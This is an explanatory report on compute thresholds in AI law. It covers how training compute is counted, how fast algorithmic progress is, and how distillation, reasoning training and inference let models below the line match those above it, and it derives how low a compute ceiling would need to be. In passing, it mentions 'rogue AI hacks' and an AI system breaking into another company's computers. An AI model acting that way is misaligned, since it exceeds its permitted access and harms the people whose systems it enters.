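# Compute thresholds and other proxies in AI regulation: safety margins and their cost to innovation

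## What is a compute threshold, and why do lawmakers use one?

A compute threshold applies a legal duty, or a ban, to artificial intelligence (AI) models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data. Lawmakers count the operations in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as high.

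A rule with a compute threshold uses compute as a measurable proxy for risk, much as a drink-driving law uses blood alcohol as a proxy for dangerous driving. But as methods improve, models need less and less compute to reach a given ability. To keep covering dangerous models, the threshold must therefore be set some way below the amount of compute at which models become dangerous today. That gap is its safety margin, and the wider it is, the more low-risk work the rule covers. The debate over compute thresholds is mainly about how wide the margin has to be, what burden it imposes, and whether another proxy would work better.

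### Why regulators need a proxy

Before training starts, there is no model to examine. A regulator who wants a developer to protect a model from theft during training, for instance, has to base that requirement on something both can know in advance.

Estimating a model's risk is not much easier once the model is finished. Heim and Koessler (2024), whose *Training Compute Thresholds* is the fullest published case for using compute in this way, point out that risk depends heavily on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people are willing and able to misuse it, whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. They consider a direct estimate of risk the ideal measure. But AI has a short history and could cause harm in a huge number of ways, so any estimate relies on expert judgment and may leave out an important scenario.

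Heim and Koessler split the lawmaker's task into five questions: which risks the law should counter, which models could pose them, what measurable feature those models share, at what value of that feature the law begins to apply, and what developers of models above that value must do. Compute is an answer only to the third question. Someone can accept it as the best feature to measure and still think that a particular threshold is wrong, or that the duties it triggers are too heavy for so rough a measure.

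### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, a common AI processor with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, and a thousand of them perform about 1.9 × 10²³.

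For a language model that is still on paper, a developer can estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from counting what happens to each parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameter afterward takes about four more. (Some models use only a part of their parameters for any one token, and then only that part counts.)

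Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. With the same text, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about twelve weeks on 16,000 A100 chips working at top speed. Real runs take longer, because chips rarely work at top speed.

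The law has to specify which operations count toward the total. After the first, text-prediction stage (pre-training), developers train a model further, by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would leave this post-training out, since in 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a nuisance. But a recital to the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data, and the laws of California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The wider count seems more prudent, because the argument for leaving post-training out holds only while post-training stays small.

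### From operations to capability

The number of operations used to train a model can indicate what the model can do because of an empirical regularity that researchers call a scaling law. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how poorly it predicts on average. When developers use more compute, and divide it sensibly between a bigger model and more data, the loss falls along a smooth curve.

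Loss falls slowly as compute grows. If it is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, which is close to early published fits for language models, then ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. But small improvements in prediction have tended to come with large improvements in what models can do, because predicting the last hard-to-guess words of a proof or a program takes something like an understanding of it.

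The second step, from loss to capability, is much less regular than the first. Heim and Koessler note that on some tasks bigger models did worse for a while before further scaling restored the trend, and that abilities can appear to jump while loss falls gradually. The step from capability to risk is even looser, for the reasons already given about attackers, defenders and institutions. Compute is therefore linked to risk through three steps, and each adds error. For example, if each step had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. Even Heim and Koessler, who advocate using compute as a regulatory threshold, call it a "very crude proxy for risk".

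### The case for compute

They argue that compute is better than any alternative for deciding, early and cheaply, whom to look at. This argument depends mostly on the link between compute and capability, which they admit is also its most disputed part. They wrote partly in reply to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had argued that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete.

A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs many millions of dollars, so developers plan it closely and know how much compute it will use before they begin. Legal duties can therefore apply from the first day of training. California's statute makes use of this in its definition of a "frontier developer", which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes. The term covers a person who has trained a model above the threshold, or who has begun to train one and intends to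 use that much compute. On a plain reading, a startup that only fine-tunes another company's very large model is not a frontier developer, because it has not itself used that much compute.

Outsiders can also check the compute figure. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer bought without seeing the model's design or data, whereas checking a claim about capabilities requires access to the model and the skill to test it. Compute is harder to check when a developer owns its data centers, because no outside supplier has the records.

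Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test and keep its abilities intact, but if it cuts compute while using the same methods, it gets a worse model. Better methods do allow the same ability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler answer that this is ordinary progress, not evasion. That is a fair point about cheating, but it does little to reassure a regulator concerned with what the model can do, because a capable model below the threshold is just as capable whatever the developer's motives were.

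Another reason to use a compute threshold is that large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts university groups and most startups without an official having to decide who counts as small. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. These figures assume optimistic chip rental prices and exclude staff and earlier experiments. The exemption will protect fewer small developers as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that, for chips used in machine learning, the computing available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10²⁶ run would cost $35 million after about two years and about $7 million after seven, the original price of a 10²⁵ run.

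Lawmakers seem to want much the same things from a trigger. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it advises the legislature on updating the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, but they don't include how closely the trigger tracks danger, which is where compute is weakest.

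### Misses, false alarms, filters and ceilings

A rule based on a loose proxy misses some dangerous models and raises false alarms by covering some low-risk ones. Suppose that in some year developers train thirty models above 10²⁵ FLOP, five of which also exceed 10²⁶, and that two of the thirty are dangerous, one at 3 × 10²⁶ and one at 4 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ then produces one miss and four false alarms. Lowering it to 10²⁵ removes the miss but raises the false alarms to 28. No threshold avoids this tradeoff as long as the rule considers only compute. Heim and Koessler describe the tradeoff in terms of the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day. They say a threshold above the frontier may miss risky models, while one below it provides a "margin of safety" but burdens the most developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

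How much each error matters depends on what the law does when a model crosses the threshold. A filter is a threshold that triggers reporting, testing or other scrutiny but does not forbid the model. A ceiling is a threshold above which the law forbids training. Under a filter, a false alarm means some paperwork and testing for the developer, and the tests may show that the model is harmless. Under a ceiling, a false alarm stops the developer from training the model, so nobody finds out whether it would have been safe.

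Heim and Koessler defend compute as an "initial filter" but reject using it to decide which safety measures a developer must take, apart from a few precautions that the developer can drop if testing shows they are unnecessary. They argue that crude measures should trigger only light, provisional duties, with better measures used for burdensome or final ones. They find the same pattern in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and only then studies the risk in depth, and the EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users for closer assessment.

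Using a compute threshold as a filter also produces information about whether it is set at the right level. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is carrying out its law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave the public exposed. On this view, the state's disclosure duties are a way to gather evidence for later rules.

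None of this applies easily to a ceiling. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, so that fewer developers bear them. But someone who wants a ceiling to prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to set it lower, because no later testing would catch dangerous models that fall below it. This conflict is mild for a filter, because both kinds of error do fairly little harm. Most of the difficulty with safety margins comes from using a compute threshold as a ceiling.

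### The laws and their numbers

Five measures have shaped the debate. All of them use compute to decide which models deserve attention, and none forbids training above a number.

| Measure | Compute line | What crossing the line triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Notice to the government; reports on security and on test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
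| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, evaluate, mitigate and report | In force since August 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Safety plans, a means of shutdown, no release at unreasonable risk | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Published transparency reports; reports of serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
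| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Duties close to California's, plus a filed disclosure statement for large developers | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the pattern for compute thresholds. Its general threshold was higher than the compute used to train any model then in existence, and Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported reaching it by July 2024. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for biology, out of a particular fear about engineered diseases. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this lower threshold made sense, because the evidence for scaling laws in biology is thin and many specialized biology tools need so little compute that a low threshold could cover a great many developers.

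Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the 10²⁵ threshold has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, so false alarms can be corrected. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold on other criteria. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press overview, still listed the figure as 10²⁵ in October 2026. It added that Commission guidelines from July 2025 use a lower threshold, 10²³, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

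California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. An analysis by the California State Assembly defended the bill as "not onerous" because it reached only models costing over $100 million in computing power. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cost threshold would have been the stricter of the two, and it would have exempted larger and larger runs as chips became cheaper. The bill went further than the laws that followed it, because it would have barred the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Compute determined only which models were covered, while the ban depended on a judgment of risk. Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized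 ones (misses, in this report's terms) might prove just as dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still uses the 10²⁶ threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses) that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because this is a definition rather than a presumption, a developer above the line cannot argue its way out. The duties are correspondingly light. A developer that meets only the compute test must publish a fairly general transparency report and report serious incidents, while one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a detailed safety framework. The legislature also expected the threshold to miss some risky models. Its findings, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller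 companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may call for further legislation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a price test like SB 1047's. The amended version, which Governor Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, drops that test and repeats California's definition almost word for word, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The law still acts as a filter rather than a ban, because a developer can meet this requirement by filing names, addresses, owners and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The law also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, which removes some possible false alarms, though few universities could afford a run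 of that size. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states.

Compute thresholds have stayed fixed while models have grown. Training compute for leading models had been rising about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that rate it would grow from the European threshold to the Californian one in about twenty months. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed federal threshold at 10²⁵ on November 30, 2026. He placed the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, and warned that the cost would fall on smaller developers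 and help their richer rivals. His objection that the threshold would cover low-risk models is only as strong as the evidence that models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ are low-risk, and using less compute than the leading models does not prove that they are.

Some critics make the opposite complaint. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not reach a hack involving OpenAI, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, considers this a mistake. The compute threshold may not be the cause, because a law can also fall short through the duties it imposes. New York's law, for example, includes loss of control over a model among the incidents a developer must report, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI system that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody could fall outside that clause,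 regardless of how much compute went into it.

Pressure for stronger regulatory powers has grown since the summer of 2026. In November, the Governor of California put forward recommendations for binding safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the federal government's AI testing center limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". None of these proposals is law yet, and the SAFE AI Act draft does not specify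 a number. Compute is the most obvious input to limit, and a fixed limit would be a ceiling that stops developers at the same figure whether their models are harmless or dangerous.

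## How can a model trained below the line match one above it?

A compute threshold identifies the more dangerous models only if models below it are generally less capable than models above it. This is usually true of models built in the same year with the same methods, but often not of models from different years or companies. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the much stronger GPT-5 six months later, yet GPT-5 used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

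A model trained below the line can match one above it if its developers find better methods, so that each operation achieves more. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually count better training data as part of it. Developers can also use computing that the legal count leaves out or underrates, for example by letting a model reason at length before it answers or by training it on a larger model's outputs. The difference matters to lawmakers. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind pointed out that officials could deal with algorithmic progress in pre-training by updating the threshold periodically, but they doubted that a new number would be enough when the way developers train models is itself changing.

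### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and estimate how much compute a developer needs to reach it, first with one year's methods and then with a later year's. If the requirement falls from 9 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, methods have improved threefold. But developers nearly always improve their methods and increase their compute at the same time, so researchers can't tell from a better score how much each contributed.

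The usual historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started with a scaling law of this form:

loss ≈ A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then treat later models as if they had more parameters and data than they really had, raising N and D by a fixed percentage for each year. The percentages that best fit the results show how much methods improved. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two gains multiply. If better methods made both parameters and data 1.7 times as effective each year, compute would become about 2.9 times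 as effective each year.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3× a year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3× a year down to 1.8×. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference kept the eight-month estimate but gave a wider interval, with a 90% range of about 2 to 22 months, or from 64× a year down to 1.5×. People tend to quote the middle figure without the range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, uses 3× a year to illustrate that a training run needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

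Several other estimates are close to 3×. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5× a year using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. It calculates how much extra compute would have produced the growth in task length with unchanged methods, subtracts the compute developers actually added, and counts the remainder as algorithmic progress. Unlike the 2024 figure, this one includes post-training, but the assumed effect of compute on task length comes from only two model families. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more estimates: a 2025 guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3× based on the falling price of using open models. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the methods differ, though Amodei's figure is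 a guess.

The 2024 study also stops just before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Its measure, pretraining loss, would have missed the effect anyway. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a model's pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Why some estimates are much higher

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores on 38 tests into a single capability number for each of 179 models. To see what compute adds when methods stay the same, they compared models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, ten times the compute raised the capability number by about 0.39. After allowing for compute, they found that the capability numbers of the leading models rose by about 0.30 a year. A developer would have needed about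 six times as much compute to get that gain from compute alone, so their central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6× a year.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1× to 50× a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the effect of compute within a model family, which Ho and colleagues could estimate for only three generations of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family implies progress of about 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20×. Extra compute added less capability in the Llama 3.1 family, so better methods must account for more of the field's overall improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

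The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The post estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by about 60× a year, which means it halves every two months. For each of a series of levels, the post fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any model before, to measure how fast the requirement fell. It then averages the results, with weights that the author chose by judgment. In comments on the forum version, the author preferred the median across levels to the average, because a few unusual models affect it less. The author also pointed to three levels without those models, at which the requirement fell by about 17× to 26× a year.

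One reason for the gap between 3× and 60× is that the higher figure measures catch-up. A company trying to match last year's best model can copy published methods, learn from the leader's outputs and aim at established tests. The company that got there first could do none of this. Catch-up is more relevant to a compute threshold, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator needs to know how soon somebody else can do the same with 10²⁵.

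But following the record-holders can also exaggerate the speed. If outsiders underestimate the compute used to train a model, it can look like a record. A model that learned from a larger one also looks very efficient, because its training total excludes the larger model's compute, so Ho, Denain and colleagues removed such models. The catch-up estimate also lacks many proprietary models whose developers don't publish compute figures, though its author expects this to make the estimate too low, if anything. A rate of 60× a year seems hard to believe over any long period. After two years, it would let a developer match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which costs around $20,000 at the chip prices quoted earlier.

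The estimates also cover different years, and progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best scores on its capability index grew almost twice as fast as before. That is roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a METR estimate that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Neither estimate of the speedup separates better methods from more compute. But if methods alone were improving at twice the old speed, a 3× yearly gain would become 9×.

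For pre-training, 3× a year is a reasonable historical figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly summarizes the literature as "on the order of several times per year". Followers probably catch up with a known capability faster than that, but nobody has measured this rate well. According to the same survey, if progress is fast, novices could afford to train models that help them develop biological weapons soon after the leading models can provide such help.

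### Do small training runs gain as much?

All of these estimates rest on the assumption that a better method is equally useful at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed modern improvements, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Some overlapped, so all of them together gave a gain of only about 8×, rather than the 22× or so that multiplying the separate gains would have given. After adding published estimates for things they did not test, such as better data, they could explain a total gain of about 76×. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

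Most of the missing factor seems to come from methods that help large runs more than small ones. The main example is the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and is now used in nearly all language models. In the experiments, LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended that trend to the size of typical notable models in 2023 and estimated that the change of design gave a 352× gain. With the other improvements, the total gain was about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and small changes in the slope would change the result a good deal.

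Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. As developers move to larger runs, the benefit of this one invention grows, so it looks as if they keep inventing things. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the apparently steady flow of past improvements this way. The measured rate of improvement therefore depends heavily on which design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year against LSTMs but does not improve against ordinary Transformers, over which its advantage stays at 2×.

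The result is reassuring about very small developers, because someone training on a few chips has gained far less from a decade of research than the headline rates imply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20×, which is less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. The result is much less reassuring about the thresholds now in law. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is far larger than these experiments, and a developer working at that size can use almost everything that helps at 10²⁶.

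A ban on larger runs might also slow the improvement of methods, because researchers would lose both the benefit of methods that need scale and the chance to discover them. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates it with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better methods increase capability as long as their quality, A, is smaller than training compute, T. Once A is larger, further improvements in methods do nothing until somebody uses more compute. The paper accepts the evidence that past progress favored large runs, but offers another explanation, that developers looked for methods that work well in large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Under a lasting compute limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well just below it. The experiments cannot distinguish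 between these explanations because they cover a period with no such limit.

### Computing that the count misses or underrates

Better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of counted operations. Developers can also improve a model with operations that are left out of the count, or that add more to its abilities than their share of the count reflects.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of training that adds more capability than its operation count suggests. A reasoning model is trained on problems, usually ones with answers that a computer can check, and learns to work through long chains of steps before answering. According to Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind coauthors, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on difficult mathematics problems, against 50%. They believe that o1 started from GPT-4o, though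 OpenAI has not confirmed it, and that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. They think the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, their other example, went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. All of these tests have checkable answers, so the gains may be smaller in other kinds of work.

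The California and New York laws include reinforcement learning in the total, but they count every operation equally, whatever stage of training it is used for. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stops there. Another uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train a model and 8 × 10²⁴ to train it to reason. Only the first model is above the threshold of 10²⁶, although the second is probably better at mathematics and programming.

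When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so counting all training compute together did little harm. In 2025, Epoch AI and its coauthors reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute would match it in about five months. After that, reasoning training could keep growing as fast only if companies increased their whole training budgets tenfold every few months, so its growth must have slowed or must soon slow. By then, though, a large part of the total is reasoning training, whose compute has a different and poorly understood relation to capability.

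Inference compute, the computing used to run a finished model, doesn't count toward the total. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token, so reasoning for 50,000 tokens takes 10¹⁶. Making 10,000 such attempts at the same problem takes 10²⁰, a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁵ training run, but may find a solution that a single quick attempt would miss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. On that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Because users can decide how long a model works on a problem, a developer can't know this part of its ability before training starts, although knowing the figure in advance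 was one of the main attractions of using compute.

A model with tools to run programs, search the web and keep notes also achieves more than the same model answering from memory. Epoch AI and its coauthors give the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's general model much better at programming with no further training.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student benefits from the teacher's training, but a regulator who counts only the student's training run misses the teacher's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Those figures won't carry over exactly to today's much more general models, but if they did, the student of a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP teacher would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Somebody must first train the teacher, and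 the law may well cover that model. But a different company can develop the student, which can spread more widely because it is cheaper to run.

A second developer can also fine-tune a downloaded model to add new abilities for a small fraction of the original cost, and probably stay outside California's definition of a frontier developer.

Lawmakers could count more of this compute, as the EU does with synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating such data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute. Companies also train separate reward models to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and they have models write practice environments with tasks and marking schemes. A law could list each of these, but the total number of operations still wouldn't show how much each kind adds to a model's abilities. A longer list would also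 be harder for outsiders to verify, particularly when the teacher model or the data came from another company.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Companies keep the compute behind their leading models secret from competitors, so until recently outsiders could mostly only guess at it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with considerably less. These included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms as well as more compute. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

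This is the best evidence so far that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold misses very capable models. It is also surprising given Anthropic's earlier expectations. Willison (2025) recorded a message from the company saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

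McCandlish did not give a number for any model or say which ones were above 10²⁶, and "most" could include many small, cheap models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. That makes it more impressive, but it's still unclear whether the figure also includes teacher models or synthetic data. Replying to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who follows the industry's compute closely, noted that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guessed that Opus 5.5 probably had too, and that several earlier Opus models had not.

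Anthropic uses a lot of compute even if its individual training runs are small. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices quoted earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, less than 1% of that. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers and to experiments. Experiments produce better methods, but the compute they use isn't counted under a threshold for single training runs.

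McCandlish also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called that number a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic deserves some credit for candor in asking for a rule that would burden it, although its claim to be more efficient also promotes the company.

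### Can a filter afford to be wrong?

Sara Hooker, to whom Heim and Koessler were partly responding, had warned of much of this in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold soon selects the wrong models. Developers were getting more out of models through better data, fine-tuning, and techniques applied after training, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use. Small new models were also overtaking large older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B, released less than a year earlier.

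Parameter counts overstate the difference in training compute between these two models, because Meta trained its small model on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴. The newer model performed better with about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large gap for models released seven months apart. Both were well below the general thresholds in American and European law, so the comparison shows only how a threshold could fail. Anthropic's disclosure comes much closer to an actual failure.

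Heim and Koessler reply that a filter can be imperfect because better measures are used after it. Despite their criticisms, Epoch AI and its coauthors reach a similar position. They expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute, because the companies with the largest budgets also benefit from better methods.

This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms, which testing can correct, but a weaker one to complaints about misses, because a model below the threshold never reaches the stage where someone might discover the mistake. A filter can tolerate many false alarms but few misses, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch nearly all of the most capable models. A threshold of 10²⁶ no longer seems to do that, at least for Anthropic, though 10²⁵ still may.

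A developer could obey a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and still build a model as capable as the ones lawmakers wanted to prevent, by using better methods, more reinforcement learning and more compute at inference. How soon that happens depends heavily on whether methods improve by 3× a year or closer to 20×.

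## How low would a limit on compute alone have to be?

A ceiling must be low enough on its first day to allow for everything developers will learn while it is in force. Working out how low takes five quantities:

- C is the training compute with which today's methods could produce a dangerous model.
- u is the uncertainty in C. If u is 10, the real danger point may be as low as a tenth of C.
- g is the yearly gain in efficiency from better methods.
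- H is the number of years for which the limit must hold.
- p is the gain from post-training and inference that the legal count misses.

Suppose a developer trains a model right at the limit, L, at the end of the period. Better methods have by then made each operation worth gᴴ of today's, and uncounted computing multiplies the result by p. The model is about as capable as one trained today with L × gᴴ × p operations. That product must not exceed C / u, the lowest plausible danger point, so:

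L ≤ C / (u × gᴴ × p)

The part in parentheses is the safety margin.

In the simplest case, the danger point is known exactly and all computing is counted, so u and p are both 1. Let C be 10²⁶ FLOP and let the limit hold for three years. If methods improve 3× a year, the margin is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and the limit is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is 10²³ FLOP at 10× a year and about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 60×. If the danger point is uncertain by a factor of ten and uncounted computing contributes another factor of ten, each limit falls a hundredfold. The costs below use the chip prices quoted earlier.

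| Yearly gain (g) | Margin for three years of progress | Limit if u = p = 1 | Limit if u = p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP ($2.6 million) | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP ($26,000) |
| 10× | 1,000 | 10²³ FLOP ($70,000) | 10²¹ FLOP ($700) |
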